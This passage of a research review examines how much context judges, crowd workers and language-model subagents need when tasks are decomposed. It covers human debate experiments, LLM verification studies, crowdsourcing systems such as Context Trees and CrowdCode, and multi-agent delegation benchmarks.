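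One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. Judges saw four subclaims, including that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited that the film was spreading. None established that the reviewer was excited because of the political statement, and in fact the reviewer was pleased about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges could have found this gap in the text they saw, without more context. The second expert could not point it out, because no quotation shows that an argument omits something.

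Missing context also made judges reject true claims. One paragraph of a film review describes a woman named Ruth who meets a racist at the nursing home where she works, a driver whose truck belches smoke, and a stranger in a bar who gives away the plot of her new book. No single sentence praises the film, but the whole paragraph conveys that the reviewer likes it. A few short quotations from it would show only unpleasant incidents.

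That paragraph has about 750 characters, nearly four times the limit for a quotation but only 15% of a typical review. A judge allowed to read twice as much could have read it. Ought instead expected larger trees to help, which would require an expert to explain in words how the incidents create a favourable impression. Indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to 6 of the 12 rejections of true claims under the same rule, and mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments contributed to 8, so limited context was often only part of the cause.

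### Debates about stories the judge has not read

Later experiments used texts several times as long. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, published a set of multiple-choice questions about articles and stories, many of them science fiction of around 5,000 words. They classed a question as hard if most people who had 45 seconds with the text got it wrong. They also asked people who had read the whole text how much of it a reader would need, which is close to asking for the context share:

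| Context needed | Hard questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence or two | 18.7% | 26.1% |
| At least a long paragraph or two, but less than a third | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| A third or more | 26.1% | 21.7% |

The readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance, so the percentages are rough. They also made their estimates in hindsight, already knowing where the answer was. Still, hard questions did not need much more text than the others. People given 45 seconds may fail partly because they can't find the right paragraph or because they choose a tempting wrong answer.

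Two studies from 2022 tested whether arguments make up for a lack of reading time. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with a story, enough to read about 7 percent of it. Some workers also saw up to three short quotations for each of two possible answers, and others saw the quotations with a written argument for each answer. The quotations made people more accurate, but adding arguments did not improve accuracy further.

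The writers had worked independently, so neither responded to the other's argument. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments. They also selected the better half of their judges and allowed five minutes per judgment, enough to read about a quarter of a story. When judges had only a weak incentive to abstain if unsure, those who saw both rounds of argument were right 72.2 percent of the time, and those who saw only quotations were right 74.8 percent of the time. The difference was not statistically significant.

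In both studies, even the judges who were given no arguments had quotations chosen by someone who knew the whole story, and could look around the text themselves. Arguments could therefore help only by adding to a brief that already contained the most useful evidence.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let judges read the story at all. Two debaters who had read it argued for different answers, and the judge could question them for as many rounds as they chose, losing a few points for each round. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, of which at most 250 could be verified quotations. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and readers had marked the questions as needing more than a sentence or two of the text to answer. Most of the participants were members of New York University's debate team.

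Judges chose correctly in 84 percent of debates, and 74 percent of the time when a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. The researchers estimated that someone who had read the story would have scored about 92.5 percent.

The average debate revealed 3.5 percent of the story, or about 970 characters. Including the debaters' own words, the judge read around 3,600 characters. Single experts revealed more, 5.8 percent, but judges did worse with them, so the choice of passages and the presence of an opponent mattered more than the amount of text. Judges' failure to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest expert contributed to 52 percent of their errors with single experts. In debate, the opponent could supply that evidence, but 46 percent of the errors involved an honest debater who failed to use something important in the story.

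Judges managed with a context share of 0.035 on questions that readers thought needed at least a paragraph or two. But two debaters had to read the whole story for each judge, so the overhead ratio in text read was at least 2.1. If neither debater notices a pattern scattered across the story, the judge cannot know it exists.

The 2022 and 2023 results contradict each other less than the titles suggest, because the judges without debate had different resources. Michael and colleagues compared debate with a single expert who might be lying, while Parrish and colleagues compared it with quotations and some reading time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

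Researchers have continued to hide the story from judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) had 30 people judge arguments by language models, with a tool that verified quotations. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used a model as the judge and showed it only the transcript.

Other recent debate experiments hide no text, so they test something different. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people lacked knowledge of the scientific topic, and reading a debate on it raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped on three of five pairings of models even though the judge could see the whole problem, so retrieving evidence is not its only possible benefit.

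### Language models as judges

Since Ought's experiments, researchers have tried similar divisions with language models instead of human judges. Dividing a claim has different consequences from dividing the text it describes.

*Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023) describes a system built at Elicit that splits a summary into separate statements and checks each one against the source. On a test of invented details in summaries, this raised ChatGPT's accuracy to 71.2 percent, from 63.3 percent when it listed and checked every statement in a single pass. GPT-4 scored 76.2 percent with the method, barely above the 75.5 percent it scored by reasoning step by step about the whole summary. Every checker in this test saw the full document, so the context share was close to 1. When the summary covered eight research abstracts, a checker saw only the abstracts that the sentence cited.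 If a sentence cites one of the eight, the share falls to about an eighth, because the writer of the summary has already recorded which source matters.

Splitting a claim can remove context. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) tested a method that divides a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, and looks for evidence on each part separately. If the claim is that a mayor opened a bridge in 2019, one document may show that the mayor opened a bridge and another that some bridge opened in 2019, though neither supports the whole claim. On one set of short factual claims, this reduced a small model's accuracy from 88.7 to 61.1 percent. Checking the evidence again against the full claim raised it to 78.7 percent. The missing context was only one sentence, so including it would have added little to each brief.

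Dey and Collomosse call evidence an "undercutter" if it supports a claim only until the reader sees the surrounding text, as with the quotation about rich kids. Their second check does not solve this problem, because it compares the quotation with the full claim but not with the rest of the document.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) examines how much of the source a judge needs. For 166 answers to questions about retrieved passages, the judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each statement it had to check, which made up 11 percent of the source. It found 90.8 percent of the errors that human annotators had marked, compared with 92.7 percent when it saw the whole source. It also produced slightly more false positives, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36.

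A context share of 0.11 was therefore nearly enough, but the test favours evidence that resembles the statement. For the claim about high-school activists, the most similar sentences would probably be the ones about rich kids and brats. Selecting by similarity could easily leave out the remark about a college graduate, which shares almost no words with the claim.

A more capable judge did not make up for a missing source. Kumar and colleagues tested three models on 1,100 claims from a mixture of fact-checking datasets and measured balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.5. The models' prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17, but all three scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

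In Ought's film-review experiment, the judge of the main claim saw subclaims in place of the review. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) tested a similar replacement. A model read two answers to a question and recorded their strengths, errors and relevant evidence, and a second call to the model chose the better answer from this record alone. When the judge wrote down the same kind of evidence but could still see the answers, its agreement with human preferences was 76.0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75.6 percent for GPT-5. When the judge saw only the record, agreement was 71.7 and 70.0 percent, respectively.

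A typical pair of answers totaled between 1,000 and 3,100 characters, short enough for the second call to have read easily. The most likely explanation is that the record omitted distinctions that turned out to matter. Singh considers this plausible but unproven, because the procedure also added a separate call and prevented any correction of the record.

Ought wanted judgments that could train a model, so it matters what happens when a model acts on reports from a poorly informed judge. Kumar and colleagues had models revise their own responses to instructions with requirements that a program could check, such as length or format. Before revision, the responses met 84 percent of the requirements. After the models acted on reports from a judge that had seen only the response, they met 70 percent. Reports from a judge that had also seen the instruction raised the figure to 88 percent, but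 telling the models to revise without any report raised it to 87 percent. The uninformed judge lowered the figure mainly by complaining about things that were already right. In another test, on 300 of the responses, the judge saw what the user wanted but not the specific requirements, and acting on its reports still lowered the share of requirements met by 8 percentage points.

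## Crowdsourcing studies of how much context workers need

Paid online workers are usually new to the problem they are helping with. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a requester posts tasks that take a few minutes, and anyone who meets the requirements can do one for a fee. The requester usually designs the steps in advance, whereas in factored cognition each worker may split a question further. The instructions may also tell everyone what the project is for. Because the requester pays for every piece, these studies can often report overhead in dollars.

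### What a brief costs the person who writes it

Most crowd tasks need little context, because tasks that need little context are the easiest to describe. In *Communicating Context to the Crowd for Complex Writing Tasks*, Salehi, Teevan and colleagues (2017) studied a harder case, in which a worker improves a paragraph for someone else. The worker doesn't know what the requester has in mind, and explaining it can take more effort than it is worth.

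The researchers started with 66 mediocre paragraphs and collected extra context about them in five ways, which Torres (2021) lists in *Examined Methods*, a summary on the study-notes website 1Cademy. The requester could answer general questions, answer specific questions, comment and edit freely, highlight strengths and weaknesses, or name the main problem.

The best method depended on the state of the draft. For weak paragraphs, naming the main problem raised quality scores the most. It also took little effort, because the requester had to think about only one issue. Highlights took little effort too, but they and the specific questions helped weak paragraphs least. 1Cademy's *Practical implications* (2021) attributes this to how closely both methods follow the existing text. A highlight can mark a clumsy sentence, but it can't easily convey that the whole paragraph answers the wrong question.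 Free comments could convey that, but requesters who wrote them often fixed small things instead.

Salehi and colleagues found that highlights were more useful for later drafts. By then the worker can probably tell from the draft what the paragraph is for and mainly needs to know where it falls short. A highlight shows this the same way a pointer does, without the requester having to write anything.

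1Cademy's *Study 1* reports that limited communication can be counter-productive once a paragraph is good, although the paper's abstract mentions no such effect. The effect is plausible, because a worker who has to change something but doesn't know what the requester likes about the text can easily spoil it. Language models did something similar when they revised their responses on the advice of a judge that had not seen the instructions.

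Salehi and colleagues then built a system that asks for different context at different stages. The researchers who tried it took 10.6 minutes on average and rated the mental demand at 3.2 out of 5, according to 1Cademy's *Result*. The paragraphs they got back matched what they would have written in content but not in style. They would use the system again for a blog post, but not for professional writing. Spending ten minutes on the brief is worthwhile if the paragraph would have taken an hour to write, but it saves no time for someone who could write it in ten minutes.

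Delegating becomes less worthwhile as tasks get smaller, because a brief has a minimum length. *Microtask Programming* (LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier programming experiments in which a manager wrote each small task by hand and evaluated the result. For short tasks, this took the manager longer than doing the work alone.

### Summaries that go up a tree and come back down

Workers can also write the shared context themselves. Verroios and Bernstein (2014) tested this in *Context Trees* by asking workers to rate how much each part of a film or story matters to the plot, a task that isolated workers do badly.

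In Barbara D'Amato's short story *Hard Feelings*, two police officers touch a man lying in a burning apartment. One remembers him as warm and the other as cold, and their superiors suspect that they left him to die. At the end, we learn that he was already dead. One officer had just been handling snow and the other had been touching a hot wall, so the same skin felt different to each of them. A worker who reads only the passage about the snow has no reason to think it important.

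The researchers cut the 4,193-word story into 29 passages of about 145 words, and a 104-minute film into 30 scenes. For the story, the work then went as follows:

1. A worker read four neighbouring passages, about 14 percent of the story, and summarised them. Four workers did this for each group of passages.
2. Other workers read the summaries of three neighbouring groups, voted for the best summary of each, and wrote one that covered all three. This continued until a single summary covered the story. One representative passage went up with each summary, so that workers higher in the tree could see some of the original text.
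3. A new set of workers rated the parts. Each rater read the overall summary and the more detailed ones on the path down to a single group, then described the most important event in each part of the group and rated it from 1 to 7.
4. A program scaled the ratings so that no part could score higher than the section containing it. If a section had a score of 0.5 and a rater gave its three parts 3, 3 and 6, the parts scored 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

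The scaling is necessary because raters can compare the passages in front of them but tend to overrate whatever they have spent time on. For example, a worker rating a dull section may give its best scene a 7.

Verroios and Bernstein compared the tree with isolated workers and with workers who saw everything. Four experienced freelance reviewers, who also saw everything, set the standard. Each figure below pays for four ratings of every part:

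| What each rater saw | Cost for the film | Cost for the story |
|---|---|---|
| Four consecutive scenes or passages | $60 | $22 |
| A few scenes or passages, with the summaries above them | $210 | $70 |
| The whole film or story | $80 | $40 |

Each method was scored by how many of its top-rated scenes were also among the reviewers' top scenes. For the film, the tree got three to four times as many right as isolated workers did on lists of fewer than nine scenes. On lists of five or more, it came very close to workers who had watched the whole film. For the story, the tree was about 50 percent better than isolated workers on lists of up to 11 passages. Workers who had read the whole story did significantly better than the tree on a list of six, but the gap was small on longer lists. In one sample of the tree's ratings, the top five passages included both the snow and the hot wall, as did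 the reviewers' top five.

The tree cost about 2.6 times as much as hiring workers who saw everything for the film, and 1.75 times as much for the story. For inputs this short, it was not worth the money, because showing workers everything was cheaper and at least as accurate. The researchers did not make this comparison, but the $210 spent on the film's tree would have paid for ten people to watch the whole film, rather than the four who did.

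The tree is meant for material that nobody will read in full. Verroios and Bernstein estimated that, with groups of about four, the tree takes roughly three times the work of a single pass over the material, however long the material is. The ratio stays constant because each summary is short and covers several parts. Their estimate leaves out the path of summaries that a rater reads on the way down, but with groups of four, a text a thousand times as long would add only five summaries to that path. The context share would fall as the text got longer, if short summaries could still contain what the raters needed.

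It is uncertain whether they can, because the people who write the first summaries have not read the ending. Someone who summarises the passage about the snow may leave the snow out. The last raters on the way back down partly make up for this, because they reread the original passages knowing how the story ends. But if the raters above them gave the section a low score because its summary seemed dull, the scaling still lowers the passage's score.

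The researchers also tested a cheaper design in which raters got the overall summary but none of the summaries below it. This worked nearly as well as the full tree for the story, because the overall summary mentioned almost every important event, but not for the film, because the summary left out too many plot details. A single shared summary is therefore enough unless the whole is too detailed to fit into it, in which case the intermediate summaries are useful.

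Raters also needed a list of agreed character names, which no summary could supply. Workers in one group might call a character by her first name while workers in another used her surname, which made the summaries hard to combine. The requester had to provide the list at the start.

### What overlapping pieces can catch

Verroios and Bernstein also used the tree on a puzzle made of 462,400 words in a 680-by-680 grid. Related words, such as "horse, dog, cat, giraffe", form the lines and curves of letters and digits, and sequences of those letters and digits form a picture of a tennis player. Workers at the bottom of the tree looked for related words in ten-by-ten squares, each about 0.02 percent of the puzzle.

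Much of the player's racket and torso was lost on the way up the tree. Workers then saw the rough picture and rated how much each element contributed to it, and the missing parts became much clearer. The experiment had no comparison group, but it shows that the tree can work with a far smaller share of the context than the story required. The case is also artificial because its designers hid the picture in layers that match the levels of the tree.

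Workers missed some sequences that crossed the border between two squares, because neither worker saw enough of them. They would have caught many of these if the squares had overlapped. If each square began five words after the last instead of ten, any sequence that fits within a six-by-six area would lie entirely within at least one square. The workers would read about four times as much in total, but no worker would read more than before.

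Overlap helps only with connections between neighbouring passages. In *Hard Feelings*, the snow and its explanation are so far apart that the overlap would have to cover much of the story for one worker to see both.

### Programs written one function at a time

Programs divide naturally into functions, which are named parts that each do one job. A programmer can use a function without reading its code, as long as its description is accurate. In the CrowdCode system of LaToza and colleagues, a worker sees one function or one test, together with descriptions of the data it uses, and has ten minutes to work on it. Fourteen developers in two groups used CrowdCode for five hours to build the core of a simple drawing program. On average, they submitted their first piece of work in under 15 minutes.

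The two groups completed 1,008 tasks and wrote 490 lines of code and 149 tests, but neither group finished. The researchers had to edit or add 13 lines in one group's code and 102 in the other's to make the programs pass a separate set of tests.

Developers spent 37 percent of their time on submitted tasks reviewing other people's work. They also reported 63 problems with the material they received. Of these, 43 came from people writing tests, mostly because the description of what to test was unclear. One description asked for a check that an element was "correctly well-formed", without explaining what that meant. Whoever wrote it presumably knew, so one more sentence might have kept that information from being lost in the hand-off. Each reported problem became a new task for another worker, who fixed the material, but this caused a delay.

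Debugging seems to require a wide view, which Relay's chain of 41 players lacked, because the fault may be in some other function. CrowdCode gets around this by passing a suspicion along:

1. A worker whose function fails a test looks at the values that other functions returned to it.
2. If one of them contradicts that function's description, the worker types in the value it should have returned and runs the test again.
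3. If the test now passes, the worker submits the correction, and the system turns it into a new test for the other function.
4. That test fails, so another worker gets the task of debugging that function, and may pass the suspicion further.

Nobody has to read the code of two functions at once, but the method depends on someone having correctly described what each function should do.

Aghayi and LaToza (2022) measured the overhead of microtasking in *A controlled experiment on the impact of microtasking on programming*. They had 28 developers build part of an online shop in four-hour sessions. Half worked alone with an existing codebase of 2,035 lines. The others worked in two teams of seven, and each developer saw only the function they were working on.

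| | Alone, whole codebase | Team of seven, one function at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the first finished contribution | 164 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Work completed per session | 1 | 5.76 |
| Work completed per developer per hour | 1 | about 0.8 |

Reviewers who did not know which method had produced the code found no significant difference in quality. Each developer's productivity fell by a factor of 1.3, an overhead ratio of about 1.3, compared with about 12 for Ought's reading questions.

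Aghayi and LaToza did not count in that figure the decomposer's work of designing the functions and writing descriptions complete enough for a stranger. The faster start also had causes other than context. Developers working alone had to set up their own tools and download the code, while the teams opened a website where everything was ready.

### Asking colleagues what they meant

Teevan, Iqbal and von Veh, in *Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks* (2016), tested small writing tasks on people who already knew the subject. Nineteen Microsoft employees, in six groups of two to five colleagues, used a program called MicroWriter to write reports about their own projects. They entered ideas of a sentence or two, labeled them, merged labels that meant the same thing, and then wrote paragraphs. A person writing a paragraph saw only a few related ideas and didn't have to consider the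 rest of the report.

The reports averaged 724 words. The sessions that produced them lasted about 90 minutes, or nearly five hours of combined time for an average group, and the paragraphs were written separately afterwards. The researchers did not compare MicroWriter with ordinary writing, so its overhead ratio is unknown. Of the 14 people who answered a survey, seven agreed that their report was a useful starting point and none disagreed.

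Even these colleagues sometimes lacked context and had to ask one another what an idea meant before they could label it. Labels caused more trouble, because the program displayed them without the ideas they came from, and people sometimes could not recall what they had meant by their own labels. Teevan and colleagues suggest showing a few sample ideas beside each label. They also suggest letting people label their own ideas, because those workers already have the context and don't need a brief.

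The members of each group sat in the same room, except for one person who joined by Skype, so they could usually ask each other questions easily. Groups that talked more while entering ideas seemed to need less clarification later. If workers can ask questions, the decomposer doesn't have to foresee every gap, as long as someone who knows the answer is still around and the worker notices that something is missing. CrowdCode had a chat for this purpose, but on 12 occasions developers misread a function's specification and, because they thought they understood it, reported a problem that wasn't there instead of asking a question.

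Ten of the 14 respondents disliked merging labels, the least popular step. It was also the hardest to divide, since people had to compare each label with all the others. Writing the paragraphs alone was much more popular, and only one person disliked it.

### Someone who sees more than the others

Teevan and colleagues also used MicroWriter to draft the discussion section of their own paper. They entered 61 ideas, which became 20 paragraphs totaling about 1,700 words. They then tightened the text, made the terms consistent and merged related paragraphs. The program had no small task for this work, because two paragraphs that make the same point can each look fine when read alone.

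An integrator of this kind can repair inconsistencies that nobody else can see, but the draft's size is limited because all of it must fit within at least one person's context budget. Verroios and Bernstein make the same criticism of earlier crowdsourcing systems in which a single worker combined the results or workers left notes for their successors. Such systems can't handle more than one person can read. Relay's players reached this limit when the notes took up their whole turn.

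Nathan Hahn and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon built the Knowledge Accelerator to work without anyone who sees the whole. Workers combined information from many sources to answer questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain, an example from Carnegie Mellon University's (2016) announcement. Chen (2020), in *The Knowledge Accelerator*, contrasts this with systems that rely on a small group to keep track of the big picture. The results compared well with leading websites on the same topics, but practical advice probably suits this approach. Someone can understand a paragraph about using a plunger without reading the one about chemicals, whereas the snow in *Hard Feelings* makes no sense without the ending.

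Turkomatic, a system in which workers split tasks into smaller ones, shows each worker an outline of how the whole task was divided, with the current subtask highlighted. According to 1Cademy's *Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2021), this overview is critical because workers may become confused if they don't know what their piece is for, and they may need information from earlier answers. Turkomatic's developers left open how much context is best.

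An outline is short for a small project but grows with the number of pieces. For a three-level tree of 156 questions, at ten words each, the outline would be 1,560 words long, more than twenty times what Ought's 400-character limit allows. The path from the top question to a single piece has four entries, or 40 words. Context Trees gives its raters a path of this kind, which shows what a piece belongs to but not what workers on other branches are doing.

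### Plans made before the work starts

Most of these systems fix the sequence of steps before anyone begins. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018) argue that a fixed workflow reduces errors but constrains complex work, which requires people to adapt as they go. 1Cademy's *Implications for Future Design* (2021) says the problem arises in unpredictable situations where the goals evolve, and adds that some structure is still important.

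The designer of a fixed workflow decides at the start what each brief will contain, without knowing what the workers will need, just as Alice had to send Bob a message without knowing which bit he needed. Suppose one worker collects figures for a report on a company's shipping division, another writes the text and a third checks it. If the first worker discovers that the company has sold the division, the report needs a new purpose. But that worker's form has space only for figures, so the writer and the checker carry on with briefs that are now wrong.

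Workers can instead set the direction themselves. In *Mechanical Novel* (2016), a system for writing stories with a crowd, workers look at the existing draft and choose a goal before anyone revises the text. A goal is short enough for every worker to read, and workers can replace it in the next round.

LaToza and colleagues point out that a complete plan is impossible in programming, because nobody can tell from a list of requirements that a function will fail a test when neither exists yet. CrowdCode therefore creates tasks as the program develops. When someone changes a function, the system can create new tasks for the functions that rely on it.

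The difficulty is deciding which changes other workers need to know about. An early version created these tasks whenever anyone edited a function's description, even to correct a spelling mistake, and the unnecessary work substantially lowered productivity. The later version creates them only when a function's name or inputs change. The system relies on tests to catch any other change that matters, so a worker may learn of one only after a test fails.

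## Controlled tests of the context given to language-model workers

Researchers can give a language model the same subtask several times and change only the brief, because the model can start each time with no memory of earlier attempts. A study of human workers has to give each version of the brief to different people, because people remember a problem they have already read.

### Three briefs for the same worker

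In *AORCHESTRA*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on a system whose decomposer can only create workers and give the final answer. For each worker, the decomposer writes an instruction, chooses background from its own history, and picks the tools and model. The worker sees only the instruction and the background.

The test used 50 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require AI assistants to search and read files over several steps. The workers always had the same model, tools and standing instructions, but they received either no background, the decomposer's whole history, or extracts that the decomposer had selected and condensed.

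| Background sent to workers | Level 1 (19 tasks) | Level 2 (27 tasks) | Level 3 (4 tasks) | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 |
| Whole history | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 |
| Selected extracts | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 |

The paper reports percentages instead of counts. Its percentages for the three levels fit only the counts above, which give overall averages of 84, 84 and 92, but the paper reports those averages as 86, 84 and 96.

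According to Ruan and colleagues, workers with no background lacked details from earlier steps, while the whole history included irrelevant material that made the relevant parts harder to use. Both explanations are plausible, but a difference of four tasks is weak evidence for either. Even if the version with selected extracts solved every task that another version solved, plus four more, all four differences would favour the same side one time in eight by chance. The sample may also have been easy, since all three versions scored above the 80 percent that the system achieved on all 165 tasks with its best model.

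In the first row, the decomposer still wrote the instruction and could include facts from earlier steps, so the row does not show how workers perform without any context. The 42 solved tasks may partly reflect well-written instructions.

Changing the decomposer made a larger difference. With Gemini 3 Flash as the worker throughout, the system solved 57 percent of the 165 tasks when Qwen3-8B, a small model, was the decomposer. Training Qwen3-8B on 2,000 examples of delegation raised this to 68 percent, and using Gemini 3 Flash as the decomposer instead raised it to 80 percent. A decomposer also chooses the subtasks and tools, so better briefs may explain only part of the gain.

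The system cost 79 cents per task with Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, while a single agent running on that model cost 7 cents and solved 49 percent. The system therefore cost about 11 times as much, which is close to the overhead ratio Ought estimated for people, although here the extra work also produced better answers.

### Choosing what each worker needs

Selecting the right extracts is itself difficult. In *PerspectiveGap*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 33 commercial models on 110 scenarios, each with two to six workers and 7 to 13 pieces of information. A scenario might involve a dispatcher, a programmer and a reviewer, each of whom needs some of the pieces. The model had to list the pieces for each worker and, in a separate test, write the briefs. One piece was a distractor, such as advice on naming the tags in a prompt, which might help the model write briefs but would not help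 any worker.

On average, the models got 17.2 percent of scenarios entirely right, and the best, GPT-5.5, got 62 percent. Responses included an average of about 2.2 pieces that a worker should not have received, compared with about 0.5 for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 did poorly although it is strong at programming, so skill at a task doesn't guarantee skill at delegating it.

The pass rate makes the models look worse than they are, because one piece wrongly included or left out fails the whole scenario. A scenario with four workers and ten pieces requires 40 decisions, and a model that made each one correctly 96 percent of the time would pass only about one scenario in five. The scoring also counts a harmless extra sentence the same as a missing requirement. The test measures how well models select context, but because no worker carried out the briefs, it doesn't measure how much their mistakes matter.

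### Lookups that need only a name

Selecting context should be trivial in the study of web search by Stojanovska and colleagues, because every lookup is independent. They asked for the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, countries' economic growth rates and the launch years of products. The facts dated from both before and after the end of the models' training data.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B each answered in four ways: from memory, alone with web search, as a decomposer that had to delegate every lookup, and as a decomposer that could also answer from memory. Neither decomposer could search the web. The workers were copies of the decomposer's model with fresh contexts and returned only their final answers.

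| Arrangement | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 53% | 1% |
| One model with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Decomposer that must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Decomposer that may delegate | 74% | 64% |

Compulsory delegation did worse than a single agent in 21 of the 32 combinations of model, type of fact and period, and better in 10. The largest drop was in GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates, which fell from 89 to 35 percent. Qwen, usually the weakest model when working alone, did better with compulsory delegation in six of its eight combinations.

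Stojanovska and colleagues limited the number of calls but did not report totals in tokens or money. For a question about five books, a single agent could make up to 10 searches and open 15 pages. A decomposer could create up to 10 workers, each with 2 searches and 3 pages, or 20 searches and 30 pages in total. On newer facts, delegation did worse even though it was allowed twice as many searches.

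One cause was false information in the briefs. When GPT-5 had to delegate lookups of older books and told the worker what type of work a title was, it named the type correctly 93 percent of the time. For new books, it did so 6 percent of the time. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, GPT-5 told the worker to find the release year of Lord Huron's song of the same name, and the worker gave the song's correct year, 2015. *The Calamity Club* was described in the brief as a film. The worker's search results showed the actual book three times, but the worker guessed 1913, and the decomposer accepted that answer.

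A brief containing only the title would have been safer in these cases, but a rule against adding anything would also exclude useful details. Naming Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, for example, helped a worker identify the right book. A single agent also makes wrong guesses, but it still has the user's question in its context when the search results contradict them.

Delegation also reduced accuracy when a website refused access to a page. Single agents got 73 percent of the affected items right, compared with 54 percent under compulsory delegation and 52 percent under optional delegation. A single agent sees the refusal and can try another source, but a decomposer learns of it only if the worker mentions it. This did not happen when the World Bank's website refused access.

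Telling workers to report inaccessible pages raised GPT-5's accuracy on recent growth rates from 35 to 44 percent when delegation was compulsory. It lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 73 to 64 percent. Therefore, either unreported failures explain only part of the loss, or the models made poor use of the reports.

Decomposers also repeated lookups that workers had already answered correctly. This happened after 6.4 percent of correct answers about older facts and 8.8 percent of those about newer ones. In one case, gpt-oss-120b rejected a worker's correct date of 2016 for *A Gathering of Shadows* because its stored date was 2022. A bare date keeps the report short but gives the decomposer no evidence to correct its stored answer.

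### Workers who open the text themselves

A decomposer can avoid choosing extracts in advance by leaving the text where workers can look things up. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab proposed a method for this in *Recursive Language Models* (2025). Despite the similar name, it differs from the models that Yang and colleagues trained, because it is a program that surrounds an existing language model. The process goes like this:

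1. The program stores the whole input outside the model. The model sees only basic information, such as the input's length, its opening words and how to access the rest.
2. The model writes code to search the input or print parts of it, and sees a shortened version of whatever the code prints.
3. If it needs help, it writes a loop that cuts the input into pieces and sends each piece to another language model with a question.
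4. The code stores the replies, and the model writes more code to combine them into an answer.

The stored input is a pointer in Christiano's sense. A loop can also generate thousands of briefs, more than a decomposer could compose one by one.

Zhang and colleagues compared this method with GPT-5 reading the input directly. The scores are out of 100:

| Method | Questions about computer code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research across 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | Labelling and counting (131,000) | Finding pairs (32,000) |
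|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Stored input, no workers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One layer of workers | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Up to three layers | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

GPT-5 could accept at most 272,000 tokens, so the low scores in the first two columns are partly or wholly due to inputs that exceeded that limit. The other two columns are more informative because their inputs fit.

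The labelling task, from the OOLONG benchmark, gives the model a long list of short questions and asks, for example, which category is most common. A worker that labels one question needs only that question and the list of categories, and code can count the labels. In the version without workers, the model has to write code that guesses each question's category from keywords, which may be why that version scored below GPT-5 alone.

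Finding pairs means listing every two entries that together meet some condition. The task resembles searching a contract for contradictions, but here a label of one or two words can stand for each entry, and a program can compare all the labels at once. The workers' share of the context is tiny because ordinary code handles the step that involves every entry.

Using workers cost about three times as much as GPT-5 alone on the labelling task, and twice as much on the pairs task. On the document research task, using workers cost an average of 99 cents per question. Zhang and colleagues estimate that having the cheaper GPT-5-mini read all the documents once would cost $1.50 to $2.75. Dividing the work can cost less than reading everything when most of the input is irrelevant and easy to recognise as such.

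Zhang and colleagues also tested two existing programming agents with the input either in the prompt or in a file. On the labelling task, putting the input in a file raised the score of OpenCode with GPT-5 from 32 to 52 and that of Claude Code from 40 to 48, but lowered the score of OpenCode with Qwen3-Coder from 36 to 24. Access to the text helps only if the model is good at deciding what to open.

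### When extra workers do not help

Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* that most of the improvement comes from access to the stored text rather than from the use of workers. On the questions about code, Qwen3-Coder's score rose from 20.0 to 53.8 with access alone, and adding workers raised it only to 59.8. With GPT-5, adding workers lowered the score from 65.2 to 59.5.

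Alizadeh and colleagues also found that recursive language models often did worse than the model alone on inputs shorter than 131,000 tokens. The method worked better on code and structured data, where a search can locate the answer, than on dialogue histories and ordinary documents, where the evidence may be spread throughout. The film review with the supposed high-school activists belongs to the second group, although it is short enough for any current model to read whole.

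Their own method makes eight attempts and selects one based on agreement among the answers, the model's stated confidence and the length of its output. It uses no workers and scored 74.1 on the code questions with GPT-5. The attempts run at the same time, so the method takes little longer than a single attempt but requires roughly eight times the computation.

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated part of the original experiment with two other models and 20 questions per condition. Working alone, both models found every phrase hidden in a long text. With the text stored outside the model and one layer of workers, DeepSeek v3.2 found 85 percent of the phrases and Kimi K2 found 90 percent. DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds alone to 89.3 seconds with one layer of workers and 344.5 seconds with two.

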